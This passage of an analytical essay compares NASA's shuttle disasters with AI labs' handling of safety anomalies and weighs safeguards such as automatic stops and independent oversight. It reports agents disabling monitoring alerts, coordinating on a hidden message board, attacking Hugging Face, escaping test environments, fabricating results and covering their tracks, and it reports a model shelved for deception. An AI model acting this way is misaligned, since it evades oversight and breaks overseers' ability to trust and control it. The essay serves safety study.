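Some of this is easy to recognise at OpenAI, whose incident leaders didn't know about the agents' message board. But Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers might also resign, and policies change, at an organization that was learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Such cases can show how the mechanisms work, but not the number of organizations that face the same pressures and avoid disaster.

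Barkett and colleagues suggest tracking a laboratory's safety policies through successive revisions as a partial test of whether it is learning or normalizing deviance. If it is learning, its policies should change in response to new safety information, and its thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, and the wording should become more permissive. They have not yet applied the test to any revisions.

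### Trying the test on three decisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to use as its models become more capable. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change makes the policy more permissive and refers directly to competition, so it looks like normalization by the proposed test. But the new version also relied on risk reports and safety roadmaps, and that part looks more like learning if it gives outsiders more to check.

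An April 2025 revision to OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, also allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

Two revisions can't establish a trend, and their timing is almost useless as evidence. Rivals release models so often that any revision will come soon after one of their releases.

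A bigger problem is that neither change depends on earlier models having proved harmless. A company that reserves the right to lower its safeguards because of a rival does so deliberately, whereas the reviewers in Vaughan's account didn't notice how far their standard had moved. The test may help separate learning from other explanations, but it can't distinguish normalization from a conscious decision to take more risk.

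In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default setting in Claude Code so that an automated check replaced the user's approval of each action in new sessions on its individual and team plans. In the company's own tests, the check had blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people had, which makes the change look like a better example of learning. However, Anthropic had set out to discover whether the check was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This was a lower standard than careful human review, because the average user had largely stopped reading the prompts. NASA similarly judged its repairs to the foam against the damage it was used to seeing.

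### Pauses, a cancelled release and an unexplained anomaly

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September, and on 28 September it cancelled the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* relays a report that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. We wouldn't expect OpenAI to stop work because of misbehaving agents if it had come to regard them as normal.

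The pauses are weaker evidence than the cancelled release, because they followed serious incidents. NASA also grounded the shuttle for obvious dangers while it was accepting eroded O-rings. OpenAI cancelled the release because of test results, before the model had reached the public, and a company with a sufficiently loose standard would have gone ahead. But OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, so cancelling cost it less than if it had had nothing else to sell.

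OpenAI has also publicised anomalies it can't explain. In October, the company disclosed that agents doing two internal coding tasks had weakened a monitoring system and switched off its alerts, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. OpenAI said that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" and was assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, usually had an explanation for each kind of O-ring damage, which made the damage easier to accept.

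Still, a company can disclose an anomaly and then accept it, as NASA did with O-ring erosion after formally acknowledging the danger. It would be more informative to know whether OpenAI kept running similar agents while it looked for the cause.

Laboratories already had many anomalies to get used to before the July attack. METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, agents escaped from test environments, fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks.

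This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs. It would mean one incident in 1,000 if there were 44,000 runs, but one in a million if there were 44 million. A single count also can't show whether companies were becoming more tolerant of escapes. It does show that escapes were a known problem across the industry two months before agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What departing staff describe

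David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned shortly before publishing an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, finds problems and strengthens its safeguards. Robinson argues that this approach allows periodic failures whose consequences could grow as models become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, which relays a Reuters report. He attributes the approach to a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

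That optimism sounds like NASA's attitude to foam strikes. But in another passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Robinson says the need for expertise from fields such as aviation and nuclear power is new, because AI systems are far more dangerous than they were six months earlier. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI similarly wrote that practices that worked for the models of 2025 are no longer enough.

If they are right, OpenAI's standard may have stayed the same while its models became more dangerous. The company could then take too much risk even though no one had become more tolerant of anomalies. Mowshowitz disagrees that the need is new and argues that companies should have prepared before such models existed.

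Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, regrets helping to popularise iterative deployment. He accepts that companies must learn some things from experience, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success, and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, this approach is how people found out. Roon's argument applies to flaws that nobody could have discovered in advance, but it doesn't justify releasing a model with a known flaw, the situation that most resembles flying with eroded O-rings.

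People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, and Robinson acknowledged that he had engaged a public relations firm. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Achiam's view is harder to discount, because he was still at the company when he called the core of Robinson's criticism substantial and correct. But the best testimony for identifying normalization would describe a particular anomaly that once stopped work at a laboratory and later no longer stopped it.

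### Taking the risk on purpose

In Vaughan's account, the people who approved Challenger's launch believed that it was safe. AI companies, by contrast, warn publicly that people may soon be unable to control their systems, yet they continue to build them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. People who make such statements don't seem to have persuaded themselves that the danger is small.

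Barkett and colleagues distinguish normalization from the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers knowingly break safety norms because they expect to gain more than they lose. They acknowledge that some laboratories are among the most prominent sources of warnings about the risks they create. They argue that awareness of the risks won't prevent normalization while the same organizational pressures remain, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

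Someone could make such a calculation without being amoral. Imagine two companies that can each race or pause. A company values sharing the market at 50, having it alone at 100 and falling behind at 10, while a disaster would cost it 300. The chance of disaster is 10% if both race, 6% if one does and 2% if neither does. One company's expected results are then:

| This company's choice | If the other races | If the other pauses |
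| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 0.90 × 50 − 0.10 × 300 = 15 | 0.94 × 100 − 0.06 × 300 = 76 |
| Pause | 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 300 = −8.6 | 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 300 = 43 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause (43 each) to a race (15 each). Neither has misjudged the danger or changed its standard. The conclusion depends on how bad it is to fall behind. If falling behind were worth 40 instead of 10, a company whose rival was racing would do better to pause, because it would get 19.6 by pausing and 15 by racing.

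A leader who reasons like this should welcome a pause that also binds competitors, while one who thinks the danger is under control would see little need for it. Calls for a slower pace fit the first kind of leader, as do policies that make a company's safeguards depend on its rivals. But leaders risk little by calling for coordination until someone offers a binding agreement.

Leaders' statements about future systems don't reliably show what they think of current anomalies. A chief executive may believe that some later system could escape human control and still see an agent leaving notes for other agents as just a bug to patch. Official acknowledgement of a danger doesn't prove that people are worried about it, either. NASA's managers still trusted the booster joint after classifying it as a single point of failure.

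Deliberate risk-taking fits the public evidence about the leaders of AI companies better than normalization does. Normalization is more plausible, though still unproven, among the staff who deal with anomalies day to day. Leaders' risk-taking can encourage normalization among staff, because leaders who decide to race also set the release dates. OpenAI's executives reportedly cited the release schedule when two employees complained about monitoring. Staff working to such a deadline may only have to decide whether to delay a test over something that did no harm last time, without ever being asked to weigh a catastrophe against losing the race.

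## Which safeguards act on which failure

A company can halt a failing run sooner by setting a limit in advance, but this achieves little if managers raise the limit whenever it would stop a run. Putting someone independent in charge of the limit can prevent that, but it won't help an operator who doesn't notice that a run has passed the limit.

Suppose an agent updates price lists for one department, with instructions to leave other departments' files alone. In every run it also "corrects" files elsewhere, always in the same order. The first 19 are old copies that nobody uses, and the 20th feeds customers' bills. The company's limit is four outside files, after which the operator should stop the run. But the operator reacts slowly, and the agent changes six more files before the run stops. On the fourth run, when the operator is busy, it changes 18 more. After each harmless run, managers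 decide that the stop was unnecessary and raise the limit by six.

The company could add an automatic stop that ends a run as soon as it reaches the limit, or appoint an independent owner to keep the limit at four. The table shows how many outside files the agent has changed when each run stops.

| Run | Neither safeguard | Automatic stop only | Independent owner only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
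| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 22 (wrong bills) | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | – | 22 (wrong bills) | 22 (wrong bills) | 4 |

The automatic stop alone delays the harm by one run. It works every time, but by the fourth run the limit is too high to prevent the harm. The independent owner alone keeps the company safe until the operator reacts too slowly. In all three failures, the last run ends with 22 changed files, so an investigator who looked only at that run couldn't tell which safeguard was missing.

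With both safeguards, the bills stay correct, but the company has to interrupt every run, mostly over files that don't matter. The owner could reasonably raise the limit after learning what the files are for, but shouldn't raise it just because three runs did no harm. Both safeguards would still have failed if the billing file had come second in the agent's order, because the limit is based on the number of files, not their importance.

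### Keeping the standard from moving

The simplest protection against a moving standard is to compare each anomaly with the original requirement as well as with the last anomaly accepted. Reviewers can then see how far the standard has moved in total. A written requirement isn't enough by itself, since NASA's rule against debris from the shuttle's external tank stayed in force through two decades of foam strikes. NASA had also never managed to meet that rule. Changing an unrealistic requirement openly, for a reason other than having survived past violations, is better than keeping it and ignoring it.

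Waivers that expire make people reconsider an exception, but they help only if renewal depends on something new, such as a test result, and the operation stops without it. Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint separately for each flight, so NASA could hardly have made its waivers shorter.

A company can also require new evidence of safety before each deployment. Barkett and colleagues recommend this for each more capable generation of AI systems, with earlier deployments treated as "precedent rather than proof". This would put the burden of proof back on the people who want to proceed, but it would also delay systems that turn out to be safe.

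All of these protections depend on who judges the evidence. Managers with a launch date to meet can accept a weak test or renew a waiver out of habit, which is the argument for giving authority over the standard to a body outside production management.

### What NASA changed after Columbia

NASA had already tried to create such a body after Challenger, when the Presidential Commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organization, which reported to the centre's director and got its funding from the activities it oversaw.

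Other reforms were more thorough. NASA began recording all anomalies to track trends, and it let engineers take part in every level of the readiness reviews. But Vaughan describes how budget cuts later reduced the safety staff and shifted more of their work to contractors, and how trend analysis deteriorated. Successful missions helped justify the cuts because they revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle that needed less attention. Repeated success therefore weakened the safeguards as well as the standard. Vaughan adds that these reforms are easy to undervalue after Columbia, because nobody can see the mistakes they prevented.

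The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority to keep the standard from shifting. The authority would have complete control over technical questions, no responsibility for cost or schedule, and direct funding from NASA headquarters. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have the direct authority it had lacked since Challenger. Its main remedy for managers who don't reconsider in time when a problem arises during a flight was to train the mission management team to depart from routine and consult people at every rank.

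NASA started designing a new safety centre as soon as it heard that the board would recommend one, before it knew the details. The resulting NASA Engineering and Safety Center had the useful job of re-examining recurring anomalies, from the start of the shuttle programme onward, that engineers had judged harmless. But it wasn't the independent authority the board had in mind, and Vaughan wondered whether it would have enough power to overturn NASA's long-held judgments. NASA was still working on the separate authority when she wrote, in about 2005, and some insiders disliked that idea because it didn't match their view of who should be accountable.

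The board was vaguer about how to change NASA's culture. On 16 December 2003, NASA advertised for a contractor to change the culture and gave bidders until 6 January, later adding ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months. Vaughan saw this as the same deadline-driven culture the board had criticized. The contractor surveyed staff, 40% of whom responded, and proposed training managers to listen and engineers to speak up. Such training might have helped Rocha, whose question about inspecting Columbia's wing went unanswered, but it would do little about the budgets and schedules that had made foam loss acceptable.

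The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011 and never lost another crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms held, because 22 safe flights are compatible with a risk of up to 12.7% per flight, by the same calculation as for the 24 flights before Challenger. Better evidence would be a record of which anomalies the new bodies refused to accept and how those refusals affected the schedule.

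### Stopping a run in time

People can choose a stopping condition before an operation, when they aren't busy and have no progress to lose. But the crews at Little Rock and Burbank had written limits and exceeded them. A stopping condition is much more reliable if it takes effect without the operator having to notice it or agree. This is easier to arrange for an AI agent than for an aircraft close to the ground, because software can halt most runs safely. However, an agent stopped halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable.

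A reviewer who didn't start the run has the advantage of not being committed to the plan, but this helps only if the reviewer applies a sound standard. OpenAI's on-call responders apparently hadn't started the evaluation they examined on 27 June, and they still advised letting it continue.

Both safeguards sometimes stop runs that would have ended well. Suppose ten runs in 1,000 would end in harm. A stopping condition catches nine of them but also halts 5% of the other 990, or about 50 runs. About 85% of its stops are therefore false. The condition is still worth having if a harmful run does more damage than about five and a half false stops.

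Now suppose an independent reviewer examines each halted run, releasing 40 of the 50 harmless ones but also, by mistake, one of the nine harmful ones. The company avoids 40 long interruptions but allows one more harmful run. That is probably a good trade for an agent that formats documents, but probably not for one that can attack other companies' computers.

False stops from an overly sensitive stopping condition can also cause the drift in standards that an independent owner is there to prevent. If most stops turn out to be unnecessary, reviewers may start releasing runs without looking, much as Claude Code's users approved permission prompts, and managers gain an argument for raising the limit. If reviewers record why each stop was false, the owner can make the condition more precise instead of just loosening it.

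### OpenAI's plan after the July attack

The plan that OpenAI published in August 2026 acts mainly on continuation within a run. The most severe alerts summon staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. So people who want to continue have to prove that the alert is wrong, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe.

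The rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June. The responders had confirmed that agents were using a message board and moving around the network, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. They would have had to pause if OpenAI classed the activity as severe enough. The severity levels OpenAI is drawing up will cover unauthorized coordination between agents.

An agent can do a lot in thirty minutes. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face, and by 05:04 they had posted the company's credentials on their message board. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a US government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, in time to respond, but this is the company's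 own reconstruction. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

The plan does less to keep the standard from loosening. OpenAI will specify who may approve a restart, which should make a decision like the one on 7 July easier to trace. OpenAI itself will also set the thresholds for when misbehaviour in training calls for immediate containment and when a fix can wait until the next run. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees its safety practices. The committee is further removed from model development, but the plan doesn't give it an explicit veto over looser thresholds.

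Even with fixed thresholds, staff could gradually change what they count as a false alert. If message boards became common, responders might start to dismiss them within minutes while still following the 30-minute rule.

### Recommendations from outside the laboratories

Barkett and colleagues focus on the standard. They want laboratories to have safety staff who can halt a release and can't be overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also call for outside evaluators who don't depend on the developer for money or access. A company would move to the next stage of deployment only with positive evidence of safety, whereas many staged releases go ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop.

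They also recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing and refer those objections to people outside the management chain that is under pressure. The referral matters more. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered the two employees who complained about monitoring, but only by citing the release schedule.

These proposals would do little to help someone watching a single run go wrong. Barkett and colleagues call for enforceable criteria for withdrawing a system after release, which could limit the damage. But an agent can do a lot of harm before a company withdraws it, and an operator who misreads the situation may not report a problem.

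The US technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA addressed both failures in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NSA dates 16 October 2026. MeriTalk explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, so the title doesn't refer only to hypothetical future systems.

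For a run in progress, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want companies to have shutdown policies in place beforehand, both for when agents do something unintended and for when monitoring fails. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that companies should shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. Automatic shutdown doesn't depend on the judgment of an operator who wants the run to finish.

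Before restarting, a company should verify that its containment works and that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI's repair in early July might not have passed this check, since an agent was back on the internet within about a day of the restart. After an incident in training, companies should avoid recovering in a way that reinforces the behaviour that caused it. Otherwise the behaviour can persist in the model itself, which a change in staff attitudes can't fix.

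The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Staff who use this definition will find it harder to treat an escape as a routine repair. But the definition covers only uninstructed actions, and the agencies count an attacker's hidden instructions as instructions. A company could therefore not count an agent's hijacking as a near miss, although hijacked agents were Rehberger's main example of a danger that people ignore until someone exploits it.

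The main weakness is who accepts the risk. The agencies recommend that a company start or resume runs only when its senior leaders are satisfied, and that it record any remaining risk. A written record makes drift easier to discover later, but NASA also recorded the risks it accepted. The agencies recommend that outside auditors assess the controls, but they leave the decision to senior leaders, who usually also set release dates. They also allow one risk assessment to cover many runs. This is practical when a company starts thousands of runs, but an old assessment could become a reason to accept new behaviour, as the 1984 O-ring analysis did a year later. And because the practices are voluntary, a company under pressure can drop the ones that slow it down.
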